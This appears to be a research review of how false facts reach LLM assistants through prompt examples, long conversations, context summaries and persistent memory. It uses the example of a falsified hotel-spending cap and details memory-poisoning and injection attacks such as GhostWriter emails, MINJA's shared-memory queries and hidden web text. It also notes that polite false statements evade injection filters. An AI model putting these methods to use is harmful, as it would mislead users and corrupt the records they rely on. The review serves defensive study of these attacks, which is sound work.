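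The retain examples account for nearly all of that protection. When the researchers removed only those examples, specificity fell to 11.5%, below the 37.9% for the new fact with no examples, while generality rose to 99.8%. Removing the update examples lowered generality to 73.8%, and removing the copy examples made little difference. This suggests that a pasted list in which every answer is new and false could corrupt more unrelated answers than one false sentence would, making the poisoning easier to notice.

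### What the retain examples may really do

The specificity scores probably make this method look better than it is. In the unedited GPT-J, the true answers to neighbouring questions led the false ones by an average of 7.4 percentage points. With the 32 examples, the lead was 35.2 points. If the examples had not affected neighbouring facts, the lead should have stayed near 7.4 points. Some of the examples may have helped the model favour the true answers.

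An example from Wang and colleagues shows how that could happen. The edit changes the language of Ivan Ivanov-Vano, a Russian animator, from Russian to French. Two of the retain examples give Russian as the language of Roger Vitrac, a French playwright, and Christophe Moreau, a French cyclist. The model then correctly answered "Russian" for another man, Vladimir Smirnov. That answer may have come from the model's training, or the model may have copied the word from the prompt.

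Zheng and colleagues claim a 30-point advantage over ROME in specificity, which matches the difference in the true answer's average lead over the false one on neighbouring questions. But the true answer stayed ahead on slightly more of those questions with ROME (78.5%) than with their method (77.0%).

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three later studies repeated the comparison on newer models. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) scored edits by probability, as Zheng and colleagues did. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the model produced the new answer in 100 test cases. Wang and colleagues used 300 cases for most of their CounterFact results.

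| Study and model | Reliability, fact alone | Reliability, with examples | Specificity, fact alone | Specificity, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youssef and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 49.4% | 84.4% |
| Youssef and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | 99.9% | 100% | 38.6% | 81.7% |
| Nafee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 76% | 43% | 76% |
| Nafee and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 75% | 33% | 78% |
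| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 55.3% | 78.0% | 34.3% | 52.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 91.0% | 98.7% | 31.3% | 46.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, UniEdit test set | 81.7% | 39.3% | 7.0% | 11.0% |

Examples improved specificity in every row. Their effect on reliability is harder to judge. For the version without examples, Nafee and Wang's teams used an existing method that introduces the new fact with words such as "Imagine that" instead of stating it plainly. A model may treat this as make-believe, so some of the gain they report may come from dropping those words.

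On UniEdit, a set of 311,000 edits on many subjects, the version without examples scored 81.7% on reliability, more than twice the score of the version with them. Wang and colleagues call this result misleading because generality was only 22.7% and the model was merely repeating the prompt. Their objection is fair if the goal is to update a model's knowledge, but repeating the prompt is enough for an attack to work when an employee asks the expected question.

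Scores for the same method also vary widely between studies. On zsRE, a set of question-answer pairs, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 99.6% reliability for editing with examples on Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues report 64%, and Nafee and colleagues report 30% on Llama 3.1 8B. The models, prompts and scoring all differ, so none of these figures is a good estimate of what would happen in a particular company's assistant.

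Most of the models are small, too. Nafee and colleagues tested one commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, through its public interface, and Google has since replaced that model several times. Editing with examples had a reliability of 69% and a specificity of 57% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### How many examples, and in what order

GPT-J's generality fell at first, then rose steadily as more examples were added. It was 91.0% with the new fact alone, 83.5% with four examples, 85.6% with eight, 91.7% with 16 and 95.2% with 32. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model beginning to distinguish questions the new fact covers from those it doesn't. At first, it seems to apply the fact to too few rephrased questions.

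However, discarding the less useful retain examples can improve results. Nafee and colleagues ranked the examples by usefulness and discarded the lower half. In Llama 3.1 8B, ranking alone raised reliability from 76% to 81%, and discarding the lower half raised it to 86%. Together, the two steps raised specificity from 76% to 78%.

They also trained a small program to choose the retain examples and decide when to stop. It brought reliability to 89%, but specificity dropped to 66%. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same method raised reliability from 69% to 91% and lowered specificity from 57% to 46%. The program was rewarded only for getting the new answer, and it learned to discard examples that protected other facts. The "up to 17.1%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative and equals 13 percentage points.

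Wang and colleagues added penalties for failing on rephrased questions and for changing neighbouring facts. Their version averaged 91.1% reliability and 63.4% specificity over five training runs on Llama 3.2 3B. They acknowledge that specificity of around 60% is still low.

Results differ on whether the order of the examples matters. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the examples, generality changed by 0.2 points and specificity by about 2. When Wang and colleagues shuffled theirs, reliability ranged from 77% to 91%. Wang and colleagues also repeated the target fact two, four and eight times, and reliability stayed between 76.7% and 79.3%, but in the small Pythia models, stating a false capital twice had a large effect. These two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the second mention, but Wang and colleagues did not report a matching test with a single mention.

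### Prompt edits compared with weight edits

ROME and the 32 examples have similar scores on GPT-J, but ROME makes the model forget original facts far more often. Zheng and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten if its probability fell by more than half after the edit. By that measure, the model forgot 99.3% of facts under ROME, 64.1% with the new fact alone in the prompt and 50.5% with the examples. Even when a prompt successfully promotes a false answer, the true answer often keeps much of its probability.

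Changing the weights also affected other facts about the same subject more often than prompting did. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Rome, for example, "Rome" might become a likely answer to unrelated questions about the Space Needle. The researchers checked whether the new answer was at least 10% more likely for the right question than for the wrong ones. ROME, the method that changes the weights, failed this test in 24.1% of cases, compared with 1.7% for prompts with examples and 1.0% for prompts with only the new fact.

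Unlike weight edits, prompt edits add text that the model must process again with every question. Youssef and colleagues measured an average of 959 tokens, or short pieces of text, for a prompt with the worked examples. The prompt also has limited room, so a company with thousands of corrections could not include them all. Zheng and colleagues suggest storing the corrections outside the model and retrieving the relevant one for each question, which is close to what a company's document store already does.

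The prompt is a better place than the weights for a hotel cap, which finance may change next year. Context can also override edited weights, since Park and colleagues found that merely mentioning an old answer could bring it back. But storing the cap in the prompt, which lets an administrator update it without changing the weights, also lets an attacker falsify it.

### Persuasion tokens

Youssef and colleagues wanted the effect of the worked examples without their length. They added a few new tokens to a model's vocabulary, some to mark the beginning of an edit and some to mark its end. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The researchers trained only the embeddings of the new tokens.

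The training compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers under the short prompt, P_short, and under the long prompt with examples, P_examples. It minimises

KL(P_short ‖ P_examples)

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. For neighbouring facts, the target is the unedited model's output instead, so that the tokens learn to leave those facts alone.

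On Llama 3 8B, the resulting persuasion tokens had 100% reliability, 99.8% generality and 88.6% specificity. Specificity was 84.4% with the worked examples and 89.4% for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average prompt shrank from 959 tokens to 58, and the time per edit fell from 0.17 seconds to 0.03. Training took about 15.5 hours, and Youssef and colleagues estimate that it would take 398,000 uses to save that much time.

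The method is less precise when the prompt contains many edits. With 100 other edits between the new fact and the question, Llama 3's reliability stayed at 100%, but its specificity fell from 90.2% to 74.8%. If a company used the method to keep hundreds of policy figures in one prompt, the figures might interfere with each other.

The researchers warn that persuasion tokens could make prompt injection easier because the prompts are shorter. An outsider can't create the tokens by typing, since their trained embeddings must already be in the model. But if a company installed the tokens and allowed them in emails or uploaded files, an attacker could plant a document that marks a false claim as an official edit. Any operator using such tokens would need to strip them from all outside text.

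### Attacks on the examples

Two attacks from 2024 showed that altering the examples in a prompt can change a model's output without changing its weights. ICLPoison makes small changes to the wording of the examples that disturb the model's internal state and make it less accurate at its task. ICLAttack plants a trigger in the examples, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears in a new input. Both mainly concern classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive, rather than factual questions, such as how much an employee may spend on a hotel.

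The newer editing studies are closer to that problem, even though their purpose is to correct models. In the case of the Russian animator, the program by Nafee and colleagues chose a prompt with no retain examples and several statements that other Russians spoke French. The model answered "French" for Ivanov-Vano, as intended, but also for Vladimir Smirnov, whom the prompt never mentioned. False pairs can therefore establish a pattern that the model extends to new subjects. Several false hotel caps for different cities might lead an assistant to give a high figure for a city that none of them names.

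Attackers may not need access to the target model to choose effective examples. Wang and colleagues trained their selection program on Llama 3.2 3B and used it on Mistral 7B without retraining. Its reliability was 81.0%, compared with 80.1% for a version trained on Mistral. Both models are small and open, and it is unknown whether the selection would transfer to a large commercial model.

Ordinary document retrieval offered little protection in another of their tests. They used a search component that other researchers had trained to find documents for question answering, unchanged, to supply text for edits to Qwen2.5 7B. Reliability was 83.0%, but specificity was only 8.0%. The model also frequently replied that it could not determine the answer from the prompt, which Wang and colleagues say happened when the retrieved text contradicted what the model had learned. Such refusals could be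 a useful warning sign for a well-known fact, but they are less likely for a hotel cap, which the model never learned.

Retain examples, the correct pairs around a false one, can make the false pair harder to find because they can keep the assistant's other answers correct. A reviewer who asks about meals, taxis and train fares may get the right answer each time and conclude that the list is sound. The only safe check is to compare every figure in the list with the policy.

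### Whether the question-and-answer layout matters

None of these editing studies isolates the effect of format. A proper test would compare a false fact written as a sentence with the same fact written as a question and answer, using about the same number of words and the same number of repetitions. In the studies above, the prompts with examples were also much longer, mentioned other subjects and included answers that the model was supposed to leave unchanged. Any of these could explain the differences in results. The studies therefore don't test whether false question-answer pairs change a model's answers more effectively than a plain false sentence.

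Layout could matter, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that the wording of a question strongly affected which capital a model preferred. But they didn't vary how they presented the false fact.

In many situations, a more persuasive format could add little, because one plain false sentence nearly always misled most of the commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested. It rarely misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 when he told them to rely on their own knowledge. If worked examples make a false fact more persuasive than a plain sentence does, the difference should be easiest to measure under that instruction.

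## How answers shift over a long conversation

Chat software normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message. If an employee says early on that the hotel cap is 480 euros, that sentence stays in the context for every later answer until the conversation ends or the software shortens it.

The model's own replies also spread false information through the conversation. Suppose the assistant repeats a false spending cap, uses it to budget 1,440 euros for a three-night trip, and drafts an email asking a manager to approve that sum. The context now contains the cap in several places, plus a total that depends on the cap but appears without it. If the employee later says the cap was wrong, the 1,440-euro total remains in the context.

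Models seem to rely on what they have already said, as Jeripity Venkata's test suggested. The same tendency could make a false answer persist once the model has given it, but he did not test this.

### Asking before and after

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models a question, let text build up in the context, and asked the question again. It measured "stated belief" by having the model choose between two opposing statements, and behaviour by giving it a task in which each available action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

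In the debates, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position with an assigned technique, such as supplying relevant facts. Each pair of models discussed 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas, three times each. In the reading test, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and answered 51 political survey questions.

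The table gives the percentage of cases that changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 |
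| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 |

These percentages measure how often answers changed, and a change is not necessarily an error. The questions were moral, political or about whether to help with a risky request, and many have no correct answer. Some changes may have been improvements. The researchers chose safety requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused, and Claude often persuaded its opponent that a request was harmful. The main results also don't include a figure for how often a model changes its answer when someone simply asks twice, so I would not read much into the smallest percentages.

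In conversations of two to ten rounds, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude changed early and then levelled off, while the models' behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. When the models read text instead, shifts kept growing between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens of conservative material, but with progressive material they came early or not at all. The models mostly started out closer to the progressive answers, which left less room to move in that direction.

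Geng and colleagues also tried to find which sentences caused the shift. They masked those closest in meaning to each survey question and repeated the reading test on a smaller set. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 86.7% of cases when they masked ten sentences and in 90.0% when they masked 200. With progressive texts, the rate fell from 73.3% with ten sentences masked to 53.4% with 200. A shift in political opinion may therefore not come from a single sentence that someone could delete, whereas a false hotel cap usually does.

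They did not measure how long the shifts last or whether later text can reverse them.

### Persuasion on factual questions

*The Earth is Flat because...*, by Xu, Lin and colleagues, first appeared in 2023 and is the best-known early test of whether a conversation can shift a model's answers on facts. They argued with models over several turns, using repetition and appeals to logic, credibility and emotion, and got some models to assert falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat.

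Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt that test for six models. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions. After each of four persuasive turns, the researchers asked the question again outside the conversation, because a model may reject an argument in its reply and still pick the wrong option when it has to choose.

On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one 84.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. On medical questions, the same three models scored 42.9%, 12.7% and 1.5%. These scores are slightly inflated, because the formula counts a question that the model got wrong from the start as one where it avoided switching. GPT-4o-mini may also have had an advantage, since the researchers kept only questions that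 GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence.

Models sometimes changed their answers early in a conversation. In Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes came after the first persuasive message. Asking models to state how confident they were made them change their answers sooner.

The six models are now old. *SPINE* (2026) tested newer ones over longer conversations. It checked their answers every five turns and counted a model as giving way only if its first answer was correct. Every model gave way more often as the conversation went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way least often overall. The paper suggests that models hold out better on ethical questions than on factual ones because training penalises them for endorsing stereotypes but does not similarly teach them to defend correct facts.

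Huang and colleagues' results don't fit that explanation neatly, though it may be right for some models. When asked whether a post was hateful, GPT-4o-mini kept its answer 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than on general knowledge questions. Llama 3.3 70B did so only 7.2% of the time, far less often than on factual questions. So there is no obvious way to convert the moral and political shifts that Geng and colleagues measured into rates of factual error.

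A user can talk a model out of even a very well-known fact. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 conceded that the Earth is flat after the user stopped arguing about evidence and made it a matter of personal trust. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens.

Answers can also get worse in long conversations without anyone pushing a false claim. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The follow-up questions may have been harder. Either way, a wrong answer late in a conversation wasn't necessarily caused by a false claim in an earlier message.

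All these tests concern public knowledge. None of them measures how a false company figure fares over dozens of turns.

### Whether a correction removes the false claim

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user push a wrong answer three times, with growing insistence, and then tried various repairs. He tested seven open models of up to 14 billion weights on two sets of multiple-choice questions: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. His main measure is

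gap = p(wrong answer after the repair) − p(wrong answer with no pressure)

For Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro, the probability of the wrong answer rose from 0.084 to 0.957 after the third push. When the user asked the model to ignore the earlier preference, the probability fell to 0.356, still 0.272 above its starting value.

With seven models and two sets of questions, there were 14 combinations. The table shows how many returned to normal after each repair.

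| Repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| User says the earlier claim was wrong | 2 |
| System prompt warns that the user's messages may be wrong | 2 |
| User tells the model to verify the options first | 3 |
| A short neutral note replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A fresh statement of the question, excluding the user's claims, replaces it | 12 |
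| Software deletes the conversation | 14 |

A model counted as "restored" only if its accuracy and four measures of its probabilities all returned close to their original values. This strict test makes the top rows look slightly worse than they are. For example, Llama 3.1 8B failed on TruthfulQA partly because it gave the wrong answer *less* probability after the reset than at the start. The effect is still large. Across all 14 combinations, the models chose the wrong answer 41.2% of the time after the user asked them to ignore it, compared with 9.9% when nobody had pushed it.

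Deleting some of the false messages helped only partly. In the five combinations with large gaps that Shnaidman examined, the average gap was 0.462 with the full conversation. It fell to 0.408 without the most insistent message and to 0.278 without the two most insistent. It dropped to nearly zero only when he removed all three.

In these repairs, the user withdraws the wrong answer but never supplies the right one. That suits a test of learned facts, since the model should be able to recall them from training, but it would do little for a hotel cap that the model never learned. Shnaidman's most useful result for a company comes from another condition, in which he left the false messages in place and added evidence built from the test's reference answers. Accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a plain request to ignore the claim. A model given the answer ought to do well, but the result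 suggests that an employee should write "the cap is 180 euros" and attach the policy, instead of just telling the assistant to forget the earlier figure.

Repeating the false figure in a correction may make models more likely to choose it. When an earlier message mentioned the wrong answer only to say that it was incorrect, the models chose it 17.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it wasn't mentioned. The small Pythia models had a similar weakness with denials about capital cities.

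Shnaidman's conversations included the model's replies to each push, so he can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from the effect of the model repeating its earlier answers. He also reports that exploratory tests with open-ended answers gave weaker and less consistent results. These findings don't show that a large commercial assistant would fail to recover as often as these models did.

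A correction can also fail to fix work that the model has already based on an error. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash ambiguous requests and clarified them later. The requests contained no false facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. A score for leftover traces of the wrong reading was about twice as high in coding tasks (0.256) as in writing tasks (0.125), presumably because an early assumption in a program affects everything that connects to it. A wrong cap in a travel budget similarly affects the figures based on it, though on a smaller scale.

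In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its assumptions and start again from the clarified request reduced the measured traces from 0.100 to zero. Shnaidman's resets worked far less well, but his users didn't give the model a correct version to start from. Lin and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they tested, to score the results, so it scored its own answers.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

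A conversation eventually becomes too long for the model to read. Many assistants handle this with context compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the software replaces it with the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the tools that mostly work this way. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction typically starts when the conversation reaches a set fraction of the model's limit.

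Compaction could help or hurt. If the summary leaves out the false cap, the result is much like deleting the messages that contained it. If the summary keeps the cap but drops the employee's later doubts about it, the model has a false figure and no sign that anyone questioned it. Shnaidman's neutral note restored 11 of 14 combinations, but he wrote it himself and left out the wrong answer. An automatic summariser may keep the wrong answer because it isn't told which claim is false.

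In Lin and colleagues' tests, replacing the conversation with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7% but also raised the score for leftover traces from 0.177 to 0.228. They found that 62.5% of the summaries had turned an open question into a settled one, but only 5.0% had adopted the wrong reading outright.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied what summarisers add. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks involving simulated apps and checked 26,881 entries in the summaries. An automatic judge looked for each entry's source in the apps' output or the previous summary. It found no source for 67.7% of the entries listing work still to do, though it tends to overcount such cases. For exact identifiers, the figure was only 3.4%.

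The invented entries led to task failures. After setting aside nine runs with a faulty reference solution, Min and Chen traced 35 failures to the action that caused each one. In 29 of them, the model carried out an entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any app output, and three contradicted an app output. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles she had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the model sent every title in the note.

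The summariser introduced these errors, and Min and Chen planted no false claims. The low figure for identifiers suggests that summarisers copy exact details quite faithfully, so a false 480 might also survive. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summaries become less stable in length and content as conversations grow, so whether a particular figure survives may also depend partly on chance.

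A claim's source and uncertainty may be easier to lose than the claim itself. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes rewrites that keep a claim but remove who made it or how sure they were. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) found this in 55% of saved notes drawn from hearsay in conversations and 7% of those drawn from business email. Those notes were for an assistant's persistent memory, but there is the same reason to cut phrases such as "I think" or "someone told me" from a session summary.

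Later updates don't reliably correct such errors. *KEEPER* (2026) reports an episode in which a model kept running notes on its surroundings. One update corrected a false location but kept a false claim about what was in a pot, despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. The location later became wrong again.

None of these experiments measures how often the model repeats a false fact after the software has automatically summarised the long conversation containing it. A version in which the user corrects the fact before the summary would be just as useful. Min and Chen's remedy deletes summary entries that have no source, but it would keep a false cap that the assistant had read on a planted wiki page, because the page would count as a source.

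## False facts saved in an assistant's memory

If the assistant has saved a false hotel cap of 480 euros to persistent memory, the figure remains after the conversation ends. It can reappear weeks later, when the employee has forgotten the conversation it came from.

### From one session to the next

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe saving and retrieval with two functions. After session t, the software updates the memory, M:

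M_t = U(M_{t−1}, session t)

Before each session, it searches the memory for text related to the user's new request, x:

c_t = R(M_{t−1}, x_t)

U is how a particular product selects, shortens or merges notes, and R is its search method. The software adds the retrieved text, c, to the request, and the model answers from both.

The false cap only has to get through U once. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an assistant may come to write a note. It may obey a command to remember something, or follow a standing instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems important. Some assistants save a summary when a conversation ends or grows too long, and some turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

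A false hotel cap could enter the assistant's memory by any of these routes. A link could open the assistant with a prewritten request to remember the figure. The other routes need no such command. An email supposedly from finance could mention the new cap in passing, and the assistant might save it because it looks useful. The assistant might also keep the figure in a summary because several attachments repeat it, which makes it look important. Or it might help someone book a room at 450 euros and save the steps, including a check against the 480-euro limit.

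A month later, the employee asks what a hotel in Lyon may cost. The software finds the note and adds it to the context, and the assistant answers 480. The employee sees a fluent answer to an ordinary question and no suspicious email. The saved note may not show where the figure came from either. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking a note's source.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a similar scenario published by the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption containing hidden text that names a company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact about how the organisation handles travel. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company. The scenario illustrates the risk and is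 not a test result.

One false note can also lead to others. If the assistant uses the false cap to plan a trip, it may save the resulting budget as a new note. Yang and colleagues use "persistence" for the survival of the original note and "propagation" for the creation of new notes from it. Deleting the original note does not stop propagation.

### Private and shared memory

Most office assistants keep a separate memory for each user, and an outsider can normally reach it only through something the user clicks or the assistant reads.

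Some specialised assistants pool all their users' records so that the model can learn from more past cases. Any user can then add a false record just by asking questions, and anyone who later asks something similar may get the wrong answer. False entries in a shared document store or cache can also affect other users.

MINJA, the best-known attack on assistants' memory, assumes that users share a memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the attack, defends this assumption by citing several existing systems, including ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. ChatGPT is a poor example because the setting lets OpenAI train models on users' conversations but doesn't put one user's saved notes into another user's context. The paper also notes, correctly, that an attacker could reach a private memory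 by taking over the victim's account, but this requires a break-in that MINJA otherwise avoids.

### Poisoning a private memory by email

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested private memory with an attack called GhostWriter. They built an office assistant that automatically processed incoming emails and calendar invitations, and gave it a simulated working week to remember. The attacker, who had no access to the memory or the user's account, then sent one message containing a false claim or a disguised request. For example, a message might claim that a colleague's email address had changed. Later, the user made an ordinary request, such as asking the assistant to write to that colleague.

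Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios, five times each, with five memory systems and four models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran on their providers' servers, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B ran on the researchers' own computer. On average, the false content reached the memory about 98% of the time and changed the assistant's later behaviour about 60% of the time. The researchers call the second figure an activation rate "after retrieval", which may mean they left out trials in which the search missed the note. If so, the rate across all trials would be somewhat lower.

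Activation rates depended heavily on the design of the memory. ExpeL, which stores past actions as examples to learn from, had rates of 28% to 63%, depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think the model treated ExpeL's records as precedents and was less inclined to accept them as facts.

The 98% figure probably overstates the risk for assistants that save only a few selected notes. Torres and colleagues observe that current memory systems tend to keep every interaction, which makes it easy for a false claim to get in. Dash and colleagues tested two assistants that decide for themselves what to save, OpenClaw and Hermes. They counted an attack as successful once the false content was in memory, and the average success rate was 50.46%. The assistant that wrote and retrieved notes more aggressively was easier to exploit.

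Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two styles, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. They tested both styles on two tools for detecting injected instructions. A specially trained filter caught neither style. ChatGPT, prompted to look for injections, flagged 85% of the attacks in the first style but only 6% in the second. A message that mentions a new hotel cap fits the second style, so a company can't assume that its injection filter would catch it.

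### Why storage and use need separate rates

A saved falsehood does no harm until the search retrieves it and the model relies on it. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore

P(wrong answer) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

and a high value for one factor can hide a low value for another. For comparison, Torres and colleagues also tried a ready-made injection text from an existing benchmark. The assistants saved it about as often as the GhostWriter messages, but it affected later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases. Its wording didn't resemble the user's later requests, so the search seldom found it. Anyone who measured only storage would have rated the two attacks as equally dangerous.

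Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, measured retrieval and use separately for an attack that needs just one message. Part of the message covers a broad subject, such as health, so that the memory system files it under that subject. The rest is a short string that pushes the model towards an output the attacker chose in advance. They tested the attack mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with two memory systems. They did not measure how often the message is saved, because they assumed that the system logs every interaction.

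| Memory system | Retrieved | Attacker's output, once retrieved | Attacker's output overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

The search found the planted message less often as other conversations accumulated. In MemoryOS, Tian and colleagues report that it found the message for about 61% of first questions on the subject, but for about 35% across the first 50 questions. It found an ordinary paragraph on the same subject no more than 11% of the time over 50 questions. A planted hotel cap would look more like that ordinary paragraph. But a question about the hotel cap is much narrower than a question about health, so a note that answers it directly should be easier to find.

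InjecMEM is more useful as evidence about retrieval than about false facts. The attacker computes the string from the model's weights, and a string made for Qwen2.5-7B had no effect on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, though one made for two sizes at once did transfer to them. The string forces a fixed output regardless of the question, whereas a false cap works because the model reads it as information. Tian and colleagues also designed the attack for systems that store the original text. A system that rewrites messages before saving them might break the string, but it wouldn't necessarily alter a plain figure such as 480.

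Yang and colleagues measure the attack's final success rate in two ways. One is the share of test runs in which the planted content affected at least one later task, and the other is the share of all later tasks that it affected. A run in which it affects one task out of 20 counts as a success on the first measure but has a rate of only 5% on the second. They ran 155 sequences of tasks with five memory systems, and all five were susceptible to some degree. Adapting the planted text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

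### MINJA and shared memory

Dong and colleagues attacked assistants that save each question together with the model's reasoning. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the most similar past questions, including those from other users, and shows them to the model with the saved reasoning as worked examples for in-context learning.

The attacker asks an ordinary question about a patient, for example, and adds a claim that the patient's data are now stored under another patient's number. The model accepts the claim, and its reasoning is saved in the shared memory. The attacker then asks similar questions, including less of the claim each time. The model keeps making the same mistake because its earlier reasoning appears in the examples it is given. Eventually, the memory contains an innocent question followed by false reasoning. In the hotel cap example, the memory would contain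 a plain question about Lyon followed by reasoning that starts from 480 euros.

They tested a shopping assistant, a health-records assistant and one that answered exam questions, using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In each set-up, they tried nine substitutions, such as one patient or product for another. For each substitution, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions in random order with 30 or 50 ordinary ones, then asked new questions about the victim. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of the later questions produced the false reasoning. Other writers usually quote these results as above 95% and above 70%. TechRadar also attributes them to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but those models were used in a later study of health records.

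Success rates varied widely around the average. With GPT-4o, the attack on the shopping assistant succeeded 98.9% of the time. Swapping patients in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, worked 57.0% of the time. Performance on questions unrelated to the victim barely changed in the shopping and health tests, so other users would have had little reason to suspect the memory. On the exam questions, performance fell by 10 percentage points.

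User feedback doesn't necessarily keep false facts out of memory. The shopping assistant saved only records that the user judged satisfactory, but here the user is the attacker.

Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to screen the questions. With a prompt that described the patient swap, it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions in the MIMIC-III test but none in the shopping test. With a general prompt to flag anything risky, it flagged 123 of 135 attack questions and 34 of 50 harmless ones in the MIMIC-III test, and 53 of 135 attack questions in the shopping test.

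### What genuine records change

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that Dong and colleagues had tested MINJA under idealised conditions, with little in the memory beforehand. They repeated the attack on a health-records assistant, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, four of them general medical queries and two about the patient under attack. They also varied how many records the software retrieved for each question. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the wrong patient's data.

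| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

Six genuine records were enough to nearly eliminate the attack when the software retrieved three at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records about the patient tended to displace the poisoned ones in the search results. Llama took in almost all the poisoned instructions, but Sunil and colleagues think it followed the correct examples instead. Retrieving more records brought the poisoned ones back into the results. Using four attack messages instead of two made no significant difference.

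The experiment was very small, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the false claim. The software measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This favours short records with the same patient number and penalises those with an added claim. Dong and colleagues mostly used embeddings to compare meaning, and planted far more poisoned records.

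The word "idealised" is also only partly fair to the current version of the MINJA paper, because Dong and colleagues did mix ordinary questions into the memory. Raising the number of these questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second hospital database the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and in the shopping test it hardly changed. But none of those questions mentioned the victim. Genuine records about the same patient would compete more strongly with the planted ones, and Dong and colleagues didn't test them.

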